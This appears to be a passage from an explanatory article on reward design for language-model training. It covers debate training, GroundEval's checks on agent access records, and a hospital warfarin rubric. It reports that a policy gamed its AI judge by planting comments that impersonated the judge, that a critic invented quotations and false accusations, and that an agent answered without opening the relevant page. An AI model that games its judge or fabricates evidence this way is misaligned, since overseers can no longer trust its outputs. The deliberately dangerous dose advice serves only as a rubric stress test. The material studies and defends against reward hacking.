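Debate training gives the judge an opponent's argument as well as the policy's answer. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues tested this at Google DeepMind on competition-style mathematics, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026; RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback). One copy of the policy, Alice, writes a solution, and another, Bob, writes a short critique. A weaker model reads both and votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct. If six votes go to Alice, she earns a reward of 0.75 and Bob earns 0.25. Training on both roles updates the same parameters.

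Without Bob to debate her, Alice learned to exploit the judge. By 60% of the way through training, nearly all of her solutions contained comments that impersonated the judge or an opponent, and her accuracy fell even as the reward rose. With Bob, the judge stayed about as accurate as before, and Alice's accuracy levelled off instead of falling. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without it, while training on the true answers reached 77.3%. Debate raised the peak by only two points, so the more useful result is that accuracy didn't fall afterwards.

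Bob also tries to fool the judge. In early experiments without a word limit, his long critiques won almost every time, and accuracy collapsed. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they may leave too little room to explain a subtle error. When the researchers weakened the judge, Bob often invented quotations and made false accusations. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, compare Bob to a highly motivated lawyer whose arguments don't have to be fair. Only Alice's first answer matters after training, so the developer discards Bob's critiques.

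Debate makes training less efficient. Kenton and colleagues lowered the learning rate to a quarter of its usual value to keep training stable, and only half of each batch trained Alice to solve problems. Using a frozen critic instead of training one did not help.

The judge had no answer key because the researchers wanted to model tasks where none exists. A critic that could read a hidden reference could point to the passage that an answer contradicts, which might help a judge that tends to overlook it. But if that critic shares parameters with the policy, training the critic could pass hidden material to the policy, as in the self-distillation experiments of Penaloza and colleagues. To avoid this, the critic would need its own parameters, which doubles the memory required, or would have to argue without the reference.

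### Checking what an agent opened

An agent leaves a record of its searches and the files it opens, and a program can check that record without a judge. *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) uses such records to test whether an agent had a valid basis for its answer. A developer runs the agent and drafts rules from the recorded run, and a person then corrects the draft. The rules specify which places the agent must search, which files a given employee may see, and which files existed at the time the question concerns.

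The program scores the answer against the known truth and the record against the rules. It then combines the two:

score = (w_a × answer + w_t × record) × (1 − v)²

Here w_a and w_t are weights that depend on the type of question, and v is the rate of access and time violations. If half of the agent's actions break a rule, the score falls to a quarter.

In one test, an agent had to say whether an employee was involved in creating a certain page on a given date. It answered that no such page existed and named another page instead, but the page did exist and the agent had never opened it. Two leading models, shown only the question and the answer, scored the response 0.90 and 0.85. GroundEval scored the answer 0 and the record 0.273. For questions about missing items, it weights these scores at 0.3 and 0.7, so the combined score was 0.191.

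This case shows the value of knowing the truth more than the value of the record, because a grounded judge who knew that the page existed could have rejected the answer without seeing what the agent opened. The judge needs the record when an agent reaches a right answer in a way that should not count, for example by using a report from 12 March to say what an employee could have known on 5 March. Flynt describes such cases, but the agent's answer was wrong in all three worked examples.

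The test used one model and 96 questions about a simulated company, and did not train an agent on the score. An agent trained on the score might learn to open every required file without using their contents. The program also can't detect evidence that reaches the agent outside the recorded tools. Each new system needs its own software to capture the record and a person to review the rules.

### Choosing safeguards for a medical model

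Suppose a hospital wants to train a model to answer patients' questions from the prompt alone, with a judge that holds the hospital's treatment guidelines. One question is "My mother takes warfarin. Can she take ibuprofen for a headache?" Warfarin prevents blood clots, and ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding in people who take it. The rubric has four criteria, with a total weight of 3.0. The response

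- advises against ibuprofen because of the bleeding risk (1.0);
- says to get urgent help if the headache is sudden and severe or follows a fall (1.0);
- suggests paracetamol as the usual alternative (0.7);
- says that regular paracetamol can strengthen warfarin's effect (0.3).

The developer should first remove any criterion the policy cannot meet, such as the clinic's telephone number, for the same reason that the bank's reward counted only verified claims. The next step is to attack the rubric while the quality judge has access to the guidelines. The attacker might write an answer that meets all four criteria but also advises doubling the next dose of warfarin after a missed one. Adding a fifth criterion penalizing this advice with weight 1.0 would lower the reward only from 1.00 to 0.75. A contradiction check that cancels the whole reward is a better repair for an error this dangerous.

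The model also needs a safe response when it lacks the information to answer. The developer could give a score of at least 0.60 to an answer that states its uncertainty, refers the patient to a pharmacist or doctor, and explains when to seek urgent help.

| Response | Rubric alone | With the contradiction check and referral credit |
|---|---|---|
| Meets all four criteria | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Meets the first three | 0.90 | 0.90 |
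| Meets all four, then says to double a dose | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Admits uncertainty, refers the patient and explains when to seek urgent help | 0.33 | 0.60 |

If an answer's expected reward is 0.90 without a contradiction and 0 with one, answering earns more than referring when the chance of avoiding a contradiction exceeds 0.60/0.90, or 67%. Without the referral credit, the threshold would be 0.33/0.90, or 37%, which is far too low for advice about warfarin. Raising the credit further would make the model more cautious, but it would also refer more patients whose questions it could answer. The developer should therefore track referrals on questions that the untrained model already answered correctly.

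Optimising a prompt against this reward before the full run would take little compute and could expose remaining exploits. If the highest-scoring prompts contain an instruction to refer every patient, the credit for referral is too high.

During training, a length limit like Meta's would curb padding. A stronger judge with the guidelines should score answers to new questions every 20 steps or so, and training should stop when the score it gives or the self-internalisation gap stops improving. Dropout of 30% to 50% has almost no downside and could be added for the lesser criteria, but the contradiction check and the advice about ibuprofen and urgent help should always count. The medical gains from dropout are too uncertain to justify training past the peak in the stronger judge's score.

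Debate would be a poor first choice here. The judge already has the guidelines, the published evidence on debate comes from mathematics, and a critic would earn reward for persuading the judge that sound medical advice was wrong. Debate would make more sense if the judge kept missing contradictions that a stronger model could find.

A record check is useless while the model answers from the prompt alone. If the hospital later lets the model search guidelines and patient files, the check could withhold reward from an answer based on a withdrawn guideline or another patient's file, even when the advice happens to be right.
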